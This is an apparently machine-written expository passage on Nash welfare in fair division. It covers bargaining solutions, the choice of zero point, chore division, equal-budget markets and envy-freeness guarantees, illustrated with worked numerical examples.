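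Like Nash's solution, this one doesn't depend on the units in which each person's utility is measured. But it does depend on options that neither person would expect to end up with, since Eve's maximum is what she would get if Finn got nothing. Protecting Finn's 5 points also means moving from (100, 70) to 76.9 each. Eve would lose 23% and Finn would gain about 10%, so (100, 70) is clearly better under the percentage test.

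Kensei Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, explains why the disagreement is hard to settle. If the question is what two bargainers would agree to, independence is doubtful because losing options can weaken somebody's position. If a planner already has a fixed standard for ranking outcomes, removing inferior options can't change which remaining one is best, and Nakamura argues that scale invariance is then the questionable condition. Someone who uses the product as a social criterion can therefore defend independence easily but will find scale invariance harder to defend.

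### Weaker versions of independence

Nakamura's paper keeps scale invariance and applies independence only when everyone has the same maximum, both before and after options are removed. With scale invariance, this means that removing options must not change the choice if nobody's maximum falls. Under this condition and some standard ones, the rule still uses products, but it divides each utility by that person's maximum, and the weights can vary from one option to another.

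Nakamura describes an arbitrator who consults several experts. Each expert considers a set of possible weightings and scores an option by the lowest weighted product that any of them gives. The arbitrator takes the highest of the experts' scores. With one expert who uses only equal weights, the result is Nash's solution. If that expert instead considers every possible weighting, an option's score is the smallest fraction of their maximum that anyone gets, and the result is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A single expert who considers only the weights 0.6 and 0.4, in either order, gives a result between the two.

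Dividing by the maximum does not, on its own, change how the product ranks allocations, because it divides every product by the same number. But it makes the sum and the minimum independent of each person's units. Relative utilitarianism is based on the sum of these fractions, and *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) derives it from a different set of conditions.

Peitler starts from an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's solution is to flip a coin, which ranks the coin flip above giving the item to either person. An arbitrator who maximises expected utility can't rank it above both, because the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its outcomes. Peitler therefore requires that randomising never improve on the best definite option, and that a mixture of two equally good solutions be just as good. Together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance,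 a form of symmetry and a weakened independence condition, these requirements lead to relative utilitarianism. The independence condition is weakened because the full version is incompatible with the other requirements.

The workshop shows how the rules differ (Cara's hours are first):

| Rule | Before the shortage | When Dev can make at most 1.5 items |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
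| One expert with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 3 and 3 | 3.6 and 2.4 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| Relative utilitarian | Any split | 3 and 3 |

Before the shortage, an hour brings either person a sixth of their maximum, so under relative utilitarianism it doesn't matter who gets it. Afterwards, an hour brings Dev a third of his smaller maximum, so he gets all the time he can use. Under this rule, a person can gain from having worse prospects, which is the opposite of what the critics of independence wanted.

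Nakada and Nakamura weaken independence in another way, by allowing a rule to leave some options unranked. They consider an arbitrator who has several goals in mind and can't always say which of two outcomes is better. Suppose the arbitrator is unsure how much weight Cara should have, but thinks it lies between one third and two thirds, and rejects a division only if another is better for every weight in that range. The acceptable divisions are then those that give her between 2 and 4 hours. Weakening independence in this way makes the answer less precise, but they prove that, under their conditions, the acceptable options always include those that maximise some weighted product.

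### Whether a person's maximum says anything about merit

*Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (Nakamura, 2025) gives a moral reason for dividing by each person's maximum. Suppose two people use capital to produce goods, and one is more productive. If the difference comes from talent or their parents' wealth, Nakamura thinks the less productive person should get more capital to compensate. If both had the same opportunities and similar talents, the difference reflects effort, and people should bear the consequences of their effort.

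For such cases, Nakamura treats the most a person could get as their ability and measures each person's utility as a fraction of that maximum. The rules he proposes range from maximizing the sum of these fractions to maximizing the smallest one. In the last section's example, with productivities of 4 and 1, the ordinary egalitarian rule gave the more productive person a fifth of the resource. Applied to these fractions, it gives that person half, as the Nash rule does.

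Nakamura makes clear that the argument applies only where effort explains the difference. A maximum can also be low because of circumstances. Dev's maximum fell because he ran short of materials, which may have nothing to do with how hard he works, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would still cut his time on the machine.

### Real changes and changes of units

Scale invariance raises the same difficulty as a common change of units, because the new numbers can also describe a real change. Suppose the downstream farmer's soil improves and every schedule yields ten times as much grain there. In tonnes, the schedules are now (10, 10), (6, 30) and (4, 40), the same numbers as when the downstream harvest was recorded in smaller units. Nash welfare selects B in both cases. An egalitarian would now choose A, because the downstream farmer is no longer poor and has no claim to the extra water.

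Morreau and Weymark trace this problem to the standard theory, which ranks lists of numbers without recording what the numbers measure. The economist Amartya Sen had already noted the problem for changes that affect everyone alike. Morreau and Weymark propose recording each person's scale along with the numbers, so that the ranking can respond to a real change but not to a change of units.

Recording the scales also breaks the short argument for the product. After the rescaling, (2, 8) is in new units, while (8, 2) is in the old ones. The two 8s don't measure the same thing, so symmetry gives no reason to call the lists equally good. Without that step there is no contradiction, because the rankings before and after the rescaling are the same judgement in different units.

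Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, goes further and removes the numbers. He argues that how good something is for a person is not itself a number, just as their height is not. If a ranking applies directly to how well off people are, the arbitrary choice of units does not restrict it, and invariance becomes a claim about how to judge real changes in well-being. Nebel thinks people can reasonably reject that claim, although he grants that a theory that satisfies invariance is preferable, other things being equal. He also notes that someone could believe well-being is comparable between people and still think the comparison is morally irrelevant.

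So defenders of the product can't justify it on grounds of measurement alone. If one pill could either save one person's life or relieve another's mild headache, and each has a utility of zero without it, the product is largest when they have equal chances of getting it. If the pill is worth a to the first person and b to the second, and p is the first person's chance, the product is pa × (1 − p)b, which is largest at p = 1/2 whatever a and b are. Here it is easy to compare what the two people would gain, and ignoring that comparison seems indefensible.

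### When the information is missing

The case for scale invariance is strongest when nobody can compare utilities between people. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes two views of utility numbers in bargaining theory. They have no concrete meaning in Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, while in the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions they are real amounts, such as what a person would pay. Choices between gambles can show that someone likes jazz twice as much as folk music, with silence as the zero point, but not whether they love jazz more than somebody else loves opera. Any criterion that depends on that comparison needs a conversion rate between people's utilities, and the person who supplies it will decide much of the outcome.

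People can misreport the intensity of their tastes as well as their productivity, but under Nash welfare they have no reason to do either. Moulin sees this as a considerable advantage when utility represents taste, though it matters much less when utility represents medical need, which a doctor can examine.

The protection covers only a person's scale. Moulin notes that under Nash welfare, as under the egalitarian criterion, a person always benefits from raising the point from which others measure their gains. If Dev convinces the others that he could make one item without the machine, his gain from making u₂ items in total is counted as u₂ − 1. The product of gains is then (6 − 2u₂)(u₂ − 1), which is largest at u₂ = 2. Dev gets four hours on the machine instead of three, whether or not his claim is true.

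## The zero point, and what happens near it

Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant never changes the Nash choice, but adding a constant usually does. Suppose Asha and Bram have 10 sacks of grain to divide. Asha has no other grain, and Bram already has 4 sacks. If utility is the number of sacks a person gains, the Nash choice maximises a × (10 − a), where a is Asha's share, so each gets 5. If utility is the number of sacks a person ends up with, the Nash choice maximises a × (14 − a), so Asha gets 7 and Bram gets 3, and both end up with 7.

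Counting total holdings adds 4 to Bram's utility under every division and changes nothing else.

Moving everyone's zero point by the same amount can also change the choice. In the farmers' example, schedule A gave harvests of (10, 1), B gave (6, 3) and C gave (4, 4):

| Change to both farmers' utilities | Product under A | Product under B | Product under C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 2.5 | One farmer is below zero | 1.75 | 2.25 | C |
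| None | 10 | 18 | 16 | B |
| Add 5 | 90 | 88 | 81 | A |

Subtracting 2.5 from everyone's utility leads to the egalitarian choice, and adding 5 leads to the utilitarian one. When the zero point is far below everyone, a tonne is nearly the same percentage of each person's utility, so maximising the product is nearly the same as maximising the sum. When it is just below the worst-off person, a small gain to that person is a huge percentage of their utility. Choosing a zero point therefore involves much the same judgement as choosing α, even for someone who has settled on α = 1.

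### What could count as zero

In bargaining theory, the zero point is what each person gets if there is no agreement. For Asha and Bram, this means counting only gains, because Bram keeps his 4 sacks with or without an agreement. That seems right if he grew them himself, but much less so if he took them from Asha.

Measuring gains from a no-agreement point also favours people who can make disagreement worse for others. Suppose a landowner and a labourer can earn 100 together. Without a deal, the landowner would earn 60 and the labourer nothing. The product of their gains is largest when the landowner gets 80 and the labourer 20. Now suppose the landowner can threaten to evict the labourer, who would lose the equivalent of 20. The labourer's zero point falls to −20, and the solution gives the landowner 90 and the labourer 10. The landowner gains 10 without having to carry out the threat. Nash's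 1953 theory, in which each side first chooses a threat, may predict what bargainers will do, but it gives no reason to call the result fair.

The zero point could also be each person's worst feasible outcome, which is close to the origin that Nakamura and Kaneko used. One argument for this choice is that people dividing an unknown quantity of goods can't say what the best outcome is, but they know that the worst is getting nothing. It is therefore reasonable to require that a ranking of lotteries stay the same when a new option appears that everyone likes at least as much as the option they previously liked least. Together with two standard conditions, that everyone counts equally and that a change that benefits everyone is an improvement, this requirement implies that lotteries must be ranked by the product of people's utilities, with each person's worst option as zero.

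The mirror image of this condition, for cases where the worst outcomes are the unclear ones, is that the ranking should ignore new options that nobody likes more than their previous best. Combined with the same two standard conditions, it leads to measuring each person's shortfall from their best option and preferring a smaller product of shortfalls. When two people want the same indivisible item, measuring from the worst outcomes favours a coin flip, as in Peitler's example. Measured from the best outcomes, a coin flip leaves each person a shortfall of 1/2, and the product of 1/4 is worse than the zero from giving the item to either of them. So the choice between two conditions that look equally technical determines whether the rule favours a coin flip or giving the item to one person.

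Setting the zero point at each person's worst outcome doesn't fully solve the problem of threats either. Somebody must decide which outcomes are on the list, and adding one that is terrible for a particular person lowers that person's zero point and share. If the list includes taking away Bram's 4 sacks, his zero point drops and he gets 3 of the 10 sacks instead of 5. Listing the labourer's eviction as a feasible outcome leaves the labourer 10 worse off, just as the threat did.

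A subsistence level has more obvious moral weight. If Asha needs 2 sacks to get through the winter and Bram, who has children, needs 6, the product of what they have above those levels is largest when Asha gets 5 and Bram gets 9. As with the wheelchair ramp, this covers the fixed needs first and splits the rest equally. But someone has to decide what each person needs, and people have a reason to exaggerate. The method also assumes there is enough to meet everyone's needs.

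### When somebody must get nothing

One person's zero makes the whole product zero, so the criterion can't rank the options when somebody must get nothing. In Moulin's lifeboat problem, rescuing three people gives a product of 1,000 and rescuing two gives 100, but if swimming is worth 0 instead of 1, both products are zero.

The problem also arises with ordinary goods. In an example from *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020), two of three people want only the same single item, so one of them must get nothing they want. Every allocation therefore has a Nash welfare of zero, and the criterion, taken literally, is satisfied even if the third person's favourite items go to someone who has no use for them.

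When not everyone can have utility above zero, the usual fix is to find the largest group of people who can all be above zero at once, then maximise the product of utilities within that group and give everyone else nothing. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) uses this method and describes such cases as highly unlikely in practice for goods that people can't split.

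The patched rule always selects a Pareto optimal allocation. An alternative that harmed nobody would keep the whole group above zero. It couldn't lift anyone else above zero, because the group is already as large as possible, and it couldn't help a member of the group, because that would raise a product that is already at its maximum. People outside the group also have limited grounds for complaint. When each person's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the items, no member of the group could give up any item that an excluded person wants without falling to zero.

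The product of utilities is zero whenever anyone has zero utility, so it cannot rank such allocations against each other. Adding a tiny constant to every utility fixes this. Each zero becomes a tiny factor, so if the constant is small enough, the allocation with fewer zeros ranks higher, and allocations with equally many zeros are ranked by the product of the other utilities. Algorithms use the same order of priorities. *Fair Allocation with Dichotomous Preferences over Item Complements* (2026) studies people who benefit only from complete sets of items. When someone has no complete set, its algorithm takes the items for one from people who will still have positive utility afterwards. This counts as an improvement because fewer people are left with nothing.

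This means the number of people above zero matters more than anything else, however little they get. For example, the patched rule prefers (0, 0.1, 0.1) to (0, 0, 1,000). That may be right if 0.1 is enough to keep someone alive, but not if it only makes their life slightly more comfortable.

The patch can also undermine scale invariance. Suppose Asha and Bram both want one indivisible lamp, which is worth 5 to Asha and 7 to Bram on their own scales. The rule in *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024), which covers problems where only some allocations are allowed, maximises the product of the positive utilities among all allocations with the most people above zero. Bram therefore gets the lamp, but Asha would get it if she multiplied her numbers by ten. Caragiannis and colleagues choose the group before comparing products and allow any tie-break between groups of equal size. Asha's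 scale doesn't affect the result in their version, but the tie-break alone decides who gets the lamp.

### Many small gains against one large loss

When everyone's utility is above zero, enough small gains can outweigh a large loss under this criterion. If 100 people each gain 1%, the product of utilities is multiplied by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. That is enough to offset cutting one other person's utility to about 37% of its former level.

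Suppose the one person falls to 40%. The product rises by about 8% wherever the people start, while the other two criteria give answers that depend on who is better off:

| Starting utilities | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 100 | Approves (+100 against −60) | Refuses (lowest falls from 100 to 40) | Approves |
| The 100 at 1,000 and the one at 100 | Approves (+1,000 against −60) | Refuses (lowest falls from 100 to 40) | Approves |
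| The 100 at 10 and the one at 1,000 | Refuses (+10 against −600) | Approves (lowest rises from 10 to 10.1) | Approves |

The second row is the most troubling for Nash welfare. The gains are barely noticeable and go to people who were already ten times better off than the worst-off person, who bears the loss. Rejecting the change, as the egalitarian criterion does, looks much better here. But that criterion would also reject a change in which the worst-off person lost only 1% and a million others doubled their utility, which is hard to accept.

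When everyone starts equal, Nash welfare protects the individual more than the sum does. If one person falls to 1% of their former utility, 463 people must gain 1% each to outweigh the loss under Nash welfare, compared with 100 under utilitarianism. A utilitarian would also accept a fall to zero once 101 people gained 1% each, but no number of gains makes up for a zero in the product. Raising α increases the number of gainers needed but doesn't remove the trade-off. With everyone at 100, it takes 93 people gaining 1% to justify one person's fall to 40 at α = 1, and 152 at α = 2.

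If everyone is at 100 and the zero point moves up to 50, the person who falls to 40 is below zero, and no number of 1% gains to others can justify that fall. Someone who thinks that small benefits should never add up to one person's ruin can therefore keep the product by setting zero at the level that counts as ruin, but they have to choose that level on other grounds.

### Shortfalls and chores

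When both people are below zero, the product can be higher for an outcome that is worse for both of them. Suppose Asha and Bram each need 8 sacks for the winter. Asha has none, Bram has 4, and they have 10 more to divide. If they divide them so that each has 7, both are 1 sack short, and the product of −1 and −1 is 1. If they burn the 10 sacks instead, Asha is 8 short and Bram is 4 short, and the product of −8 and −4 is 32.

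If zero means having no chores, dividing chores puts everyone below zero. One could write each person's burden as a positive number and minimise the product, but the product is lowest, at zero, when someone has no chores at all. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) note this problem in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*. Maximising the product of burdens over all divisions is no better, because it gives people the chores they hate most.

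Their replacement is a market called the competitive division. Each chore has a rate of pay, and everyone must earn the same amount. People choose the least burdensome chores that earn them that amount, and the rates are set so that every chore gets done. Nobody prefers another person's chores to their own, since anyone could have chosen those chores for the same pay. The result is also Pareto optimal. For goods, the corresponding market with equal budgets selects the allocation with the largest product of utilities.

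For chores, the product is no longer maximised or minimised, but the percentage test survives with its inequality reversed. If x is a competitive list of burdens, every feasible list y satisfies

y₁/x₁ + … + yₙ/xₙ ≥ n

so no feasible change brings percentage cuts in burdens that outweigh the percentage increases. Bogomolnaia and colleagues express this by saying that the competitive divisions are the critical points of the product of burdens among Pareto optimal divisions. These include peaks, troughs and some points where the product levels off.

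When the inequality is reversed for chores, several lists of utilities can pass the test. The proof that at most one list passes the original test relied on two sums being at most n. For chores, both sums must be at least n, and very different lists can meet that condition.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues give an example with two people and three items, which becomes a chores problem for some values. In terms of housework, Gus's burden is 1 for the laundry, 3 for the dishes and 1 for the sweeping, and Hana's is 2, 1 and 1. There are four competitive divisions. The table gives the rates of pay when each person must earn 100:

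| Gus does | Hana does | Pay for laundry, dishes, sweeping | Burdens (Gus, Hana) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Dishes, sweeping | 100, 50, 50 | (1, 2) | 2 |
| Laundry, half the sweeping | Dishes, half the sweeping | 67, 67, 67 | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 |
| Laundry, sweeping | Dishes | 50, 100, 50 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Laundry, sweeping, a sixth of the dishes | Five sixths of the dishes | 40, 120, 40 | (2.5, 0.83) | 2.08 |

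All four are Pareto optimal and free of envy, yet Gus's burden in the last is two and a half times his burden in the first. The number of solutions can grow exponentially. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) describes a problem with n people and n − 1 chores. Each person but one has a single chore they mind much less than the others, and the last person minds all the chores equally. This problem has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 competitive divisions, or 1,023 for eleven people.

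Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the Pareto optimal division with the largest product of burdens, which is competitive and almost always unique. They don't offer a moral argument for this rule, and a small change in burdens can abruptly change the division it selects. In the housework example it selects burdens of (1.5, 1.5), and it still does if Gus's burden from the dishes rises from 3 to 3.9. At 4.1, the rule gives him more of the dishes because he dislikes them more. He does about a quarter of them, plus the laundry and the sweeping, and his burden doubles to about 3.05.

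With at least four people and two chores, any rule that always picks a single Pareto optimal, envy-free outcome is discontinuous, so a small change in people's burdens can cause a large change in the result.

Finding even one solution for chores is hard in large problems. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is as hard as any problem in CLS, a class of search problems that always have a solution but probably have no fast general method. Fast methods exist for goods, and for chores when the number of people or chores is fixed, so the difficulty should matter little for a household.

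For chores, Bogomolnaia and colleagues consider an egalitarian rule more practical. It gives everyone the same fraction of the burden they would have if they did all the chores, and makes that fraction as small as possible. Gus and Hana each bear a third of their maximum burden, so Gus does the laundry and two thirds of the sweeping. When his burden from the dishes rises from 3.9 to 4.1, his total burden rises only from 1.79 to 1.81. But the rule can leave people envious, and they can gain by exaggerating how much they dislike the chores they do.

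Another way to keep the product is to measure each person's utility from the outcome in which they do every chore. All utilities are then positive and the answer is unique, but it can be unfair. Suppose Ivo's burden is 45 for the laundry and 55 for the dishes, while Jin and Kay both have burdens of 90 and 10. The product is largest when Ivo does all the laundry and the other two share the dishes. Ivo's burden is then 45, compared with 33 if he did a third of every chore, and he would much rather do Jin's half of the dishes, which would be a burden of 27.5 for him. Being spared a chore is like receiving a good, but Bogomolnaia and colleagues point out that, with three people, there are two exemptions from each chore to hand out and nobody can use more than one of them.

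Many real divisions mix goods and chores, such as the assets and debts of a business that is closing. Bogomolnaia and colleagues set zero at the situation before there was anything to divide. If some division puts everyone who could benefit above zero without harming those who could not, the competitive division maximises the product of the first group's utilities and leaves the others at zero. Suppose Gus and Hana have a treat to share in place of the sweeping. If the treat is worth 3 to each, Gus does the laundry, Hana does the dishes, they split the treat, and both end up at 0.5. If it is worth 2, both end up at zero. If it is worth less, the problem counts as dividing chores and both end up below zero.

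## Private goods: equal budgets, envy and whole items

When people can split goods freely, a market with equal budgets has only one possible list of utilities, the one with the largest product, whereas a market for chores can have several. In the goods market, equal budgets also mean that nobody prefers another person's share. Whole items, such as the furniture in an inheritance, can make some envy unavoidable, but the allocation with the largest product still limits it.

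Unless stated otherwise, people's values add up, so a share is worth the sum of its parts.

### The Eisenberg–Gale program

Suppose n people divide several goods that they can split in any proportions, with one unit of each good. Person i values the whole of good j at vᵢⱼ and receives a fraction xᵢⱼ of it, so their utility is

uᵢ = vᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + vᵢ₂xᵢ₂ + …

The Eisenberg–Gale program, which dates from 1959, is to choose the fractions that maximise

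log u₁ + … + log uₙ

so that no fraction is negative and the fractions of each good add up to at most 1. Its solution is the Nash allocation, and computers can find it quickly even for large problems.

A small extra amount d of good j raises log uᵢ by d × vᵢⱼ/uᵢ. If someone holds part of good j while another person has a higher rate vᵢⱼ/uᵢ for it, moving a little of the good to that other person raises the sum of logs. At the best allocation, everyone who holds part of good j must therefore have the same rate, and nobody can have a higher one. Call this rate pⱼ. Then

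vᵢⱼ/uᵢ ≤ pⱼ

for every person, with equality for anyone who holds part of good j. Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, use essentially this condition to recognise Nash allocations.

We can treat the rates as prices. Person i holds only goods for which pⱼ = vᵢⱼ/uᵢ, so their share costs their total value for it, uᵢ, divided by uᵢ, which is 1. By the inequality, no good gives them more than uᵢ units of utility per unit of money, so with a budget of 1 they can't do better than their current share. The Nash allocation is therefore what people would buy at these prices if everyone had a budget of 1, and all the goods would be sold.

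Conversely, any division reached by a market with equal budgets is proportionally fair. Suppose that at some prices everyone spends a budget of 1 on the best share they can afford, and all the goods are sold. Person i gets utility uᵢ from a budget of 1, so no good gives them more than uᵢ per unit of money, and any other share with utility yᵢ costs at least yᵢ/uᵢ. The n people spent n in total, so all the goods together cost n. In any other division, the ratios yᵢ/uᵢ therefore add up to at most n, which is the proportional fairness test.

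The economist Hal Varian proposed this market as a standard of fairness in 1974, and economists call its outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. It needs no real money, because the prices are used only to calculate the shares. *Matching Markets* (2021) states that the equilibrium utilities and prices are unique. The utilities are unique because only one list of utilities can pass the proportional fairness test. They determine the prices, since the price of each good is the highest value of vᵢⱼ/uᵢ for that good.

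With equal budgets, everyone could have bought anyone else's share but chose their own, so nobody envies anybody. Each person could also have spent their budget of 1 on 1/n of every good, which again shows that everyone gets at least 1/n of their total value. *Infinite-Dimensional Fisher Markets and Tractable Fair Division* (2020) extends these results to goods with infinitely many parts, such as land where each spot has its own value.

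### An orchard and a pasture

Lena and Omar inherit an orchard and a pasture, and can split either in any proportion. Lena values the orchard at 6 and the pasture at 4. Omar values them at 9 and 1.

| Criterion | Lena gets | Omar gets | Utilities (Lena, Omar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Pasture | Orchard | (4, 9) |
| Nash welfare | Pasture, 1/6 of the orchard | 5/6 of the orchard | (5, 7.5) |
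| Egalitarian | Pasture, 1/3 of the orchard | 2/3 of the orchard | (6, 6) |

The Nash prices are 1.2 for the orchard and 0.8 for the pasture. Both goods give Lena 5 units of utility per unit of money, so she is willing to buy some of each. The orchard gives Omar 7.5 per unit of money and the pasture only 1.25, so he spends his whole budget on the orchard and can afford 5/6 of it. Lena buys the rest of the orchard and all of the pasture.

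In the utilitarian division, Lena envies Omar because her share is worth 4 to her and his would be worth 6. The other two divisions leave no envy.

Suppose Omar doubles his numbers to 18 and 2 without any change in his tastes. The Nash allocation stays the same, and so does the utilitarian one here, since each good still goes to the person with the higher number. Under the egalitarian criterion, Omar's part of the orchard falls from 2/3 to 5/12, which gives both people a utility of 7.5. On his new scale, Lena's share is worth 12.5 to Omar, so he envies her. He also gets less than half of his total of 20.

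### When there is more to divide

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution removes the problem of scale by applying the egalitarian criterion to the fraction each person gets of their maximum, which here is their value for all the goods. It guarantees each of n people at least 1/n of that maximum. But the result now depends on everyone's maximum, so a new good can harm someone who doesn't want it.

Suppose Tara, Uri and Vera divide apples, barley and cheese. Each values a different good at 3 and the other two at 1 each, so each gets their favourite, worth 60% of the total to them. Then they find some dates, which are worth 4 to Uri, 4 to Vera and nothing to Tara. If Uri and Vera split the dates, each has 5 out of 9, or 56%. The rule that equalises these percentages also gives them about 7% of Tara's apples, which lowers her utility from 3 to 2.8. Under Nash welfare, Tara keeps all the apples, and Uri's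 and Vera's utilities rise from 3 to 5.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that a larger supply of goods never harms anyone under the Nash allocation, but can harm someone under this egalitarian rule when there are three or more people. They point out that this gives someone a reason to sabotage the discovery of new goods. *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (2015) studies the division of a single varied resource, such as land. It proves that, among families of rules that include the utilitarian and Nash ones, only the Nash rule both gives everyone at least 1/n of the value they place on the whole and never harms anyone when there is more to divide. The ordinary egalitarian rule also never harms anyone in this way but, as Omar found, doesn't guarantee everyone 1/n.

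These results make a strong case for Nash welfare when the goods are divisible and people's tastes have no common scale. If the numbers measured real productivity, the objections to equal shares would also apply to equal budgets.

### Envy up to one good

If two people both want the only piano, one will envy the other. Researchers therefore use a weaker standard. An allocation is envy-free up to one good if, whenever one person envies another, removing some single good from the other's share would end the envy.

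Taking turns to pick items achieves this. Each person likes their pick at least as much as anything picked later, so they can envy another person only because of that person's first pick. But the result may not be Pareto optimal. For example, two people might both prefer to swap one person's valuable item for several of the other's less valuable ones.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that any allocation of whole items with the largest product of utilities is both Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one good. It is Pareto optimal because a change that helped someone and harmed nobody would raise the product. To prove that it is envy-free up to one good, suppose instead that everyone has positive utility and one person would still envy another after any single good was removed from the other's share. Let u be the envious person's utility, w the envied person's utility, and V the envious person's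 value for the envied person's share.

1. Among the goods in the other person's share that the envious person wants, choose the one that costs its owner least relative to what it would bring the envious person. Let a be its value to the envious person and b its value to the owner. The smallest of these ratios is no larger than the ratio of the totals, so b/a ≤ w/V.

2. The envy remains without this good, so V > u + a. Combining this with the first step gives a × w > b × (u + a).

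3. Moving the good to the envious person changes the product of the two utilities from u × w to (u + a)(w − b). The difference is a × w − b × (u + a), which is positive. The original allocation therefore did not have the largest product, which is a contradiction.

The patched rule for cases where someone must get nothing has the same property.

In the earlier division of a clock, a lamp and a desk, Ann got the clock, worth 49 to her, and Ben got the lamp and the desk, together worth 51 to her. She envies him, but without the desk his share would be worth only 2 to her.

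Envy-freeness up to one good and Pareto optimality together permit some very unequal divisions. Suppose two people both value a car at 900 and each of ten books at 10. Giving one person the car and five books, for utilities of 950 and 50, is envy-free up to one good because the two shares are worth the same without the car. It is also Pareto optimal, since any change that helps one person harms the other. Maximizing Nash welfare gives one person the car and the other all ten books, for utilities of 900 and 100. Caragiannis and colleagues acknowledge that the two properties alone don't guarantee a sensible result, and argue that the Nash allocation is also intuitively fair.

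### What a person is sure to get

Another standard, the maximin share, is based on the rule that one person cuts a cake and the other chooses. It is the most value a person could be sure of getting if they divided the items into n bundles, one per person, and everyone else chose first.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, under Nash welfare, each person gets at least the fraction

2/(1 + √(4n − 3))

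of their maximin share. This is 62% for two people, 50% for three and 28% for ten, and for each n there are problems that come arbitrarily close to the bound. Allocations that are merely Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one good guarantee only 1/n.

Suppose Rosa and Sam divide a painting, a piano and a rug:

| | Painting | Piano | Rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Rosa | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Value to Sam | 0 | 62 | 38 |

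The product is largest, at 10 × 100 = 1,000, when Rosa gets only the painting. Giving her the rug as well would raise her utility by 60% and cut Sam's by 38%, and the product would fall slightly, to 16 × 62 = 992. If Rosa divided the items into two bundles, with the piano in one and the painting and rug in the other, she would be sure of at least 16 whichever bundle she got. The 10 she gets is 62.5% of that.

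Such cases seem to be rare in practice. Caragiannis and colleagues tested the rule on 1,281 real problems from Spliddit, a free website where users divided 1,000 points among the items they wanted to share. The Nash allocation gave everyone their full maximin share in more than 95% of the problems and never gave anyone less than three quarters of it.

Spliddit used to maximise total utility subject to the strongest fairness guarantee it could meet. One user, who had an inheritance to divide with his brothers, asked why the website's test version gave one of three people three of five equally valued items and the others one each. Everyone's maximin share was one item, so that division met the guarantee. Maximising Nash welfare gives two people two items each and the third person one. Spliddit switched to this method in 2016. The Game Theory Society (2024), which awarded the research its Kalai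 Prize, reports that the site served more than 250,000 users before it closed at the end of 2022.

### A stricter standard for envy

Rosa envies Sam, and only removing the piano from Sam's share ends her envy. A stricter test, envy-freeness up to any good (EFX), requires that removing any single good from the other person's share would end the envy, even the good the envious person values least. The Nash allocation fails this test because, without the rug, Sam still has a piano worth 16 to Rosa.

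Bei and colleagues cite a proof that the Nash allocation is always EFX if each item has one of at most two possible values. Whether some EFX allocation always exists is a major open problem. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (2026) lists the cases where one is known to exist. When values add up, these include three people with any number of goods, four people with at most nine goods, and larger groups with at most three different sets of values. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) gives counterexamples in which values don't add up, because extra goods are worth less to people who already have others.

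Nash welfare's guarantee also weakens when each good adds less value the more a person already has. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the Nash allocation can then fail to be envy-free up to one good. It still satisfies a weaker version, in which the envious person considers only what the other's goods would add to their own. *Computing Approximately Proportional Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Andersen, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2025) proves that everyone is also at most one good short of 1/n of their value for all the goods. When goods complement each other, like a left and a right shoe, there may be no allocation that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one good.

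### Why only the product gives this guarantee

In *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (October 2026), Celine, Suksompong and Teh proved that no other criterion based only on utilities guarantees even a much weaker form of this property, envy-freeness up to k goods. An allocation is envy-free up to k goods if removing at most k goods from another person's share always ends any envy of that share. The result holds for any k fixed in advance, even 1,000.

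*On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (Eckart, Psomas and Verma, 2024) gives an example of the difficulty for other criteria. Two people divide ten identical goods. One values each good at 1, and the other at 1 billion. The utilitarian criterion gives all ten to the second person, the egalitarian criterion gives nine to the first, and Nash welfare gives each of them five. With 10,000 goods, the utilitarian and egalitarian divisions would be just as lopsided, so removing 1,000 goods from the larger share would not end the envy.

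The theorem applies to any score f that, when all utilities are positive, is continuous in the utilities and rises whenever anyone's utility does. It concerns problems in which everyone can have positive utility at once. The proof uses only identical goods and has three steps.

1. Start with any list of positive utilities x₁, …, xₙ. Take nL identical goods, where L is a large number, and let person i value each good at xᵢ/L. An equal split gives everyone L goods and the utilities x₁, …, xₙ. If an allocation is envy-free up to k goods, everyone must have at least L − k goods, and so nobody can have more than L + (n − 1)k. As L grows with k fixed, these differences become negligible, so the utilities that the rule selects approach x₁, …, xₙ.

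2. The rule could have divided the goods differently. Giving person i about L × yᵢ/xᵢ goods produces a utility of about yᵢ, and there are enough goods for this whenever the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ add up to n. The rule preferred a list close to x, so f must score x at least as highly as y. The condition on y is the proportional fairness test with the sum of ratios at its limit.

3. Multiply one person's utility by 1 + s and another's by 1 − s, where s is small. The ratios still add up to n, so this can't raise the score. Repeating the move many times with ever smaller steps comes as close as desired to multiplying one utility by some number T and dividing the other by T. This can't raise the score either, and nor can the reverse move, so the score must stay the same. As in the argument from scale invariance, only the product can then matter.

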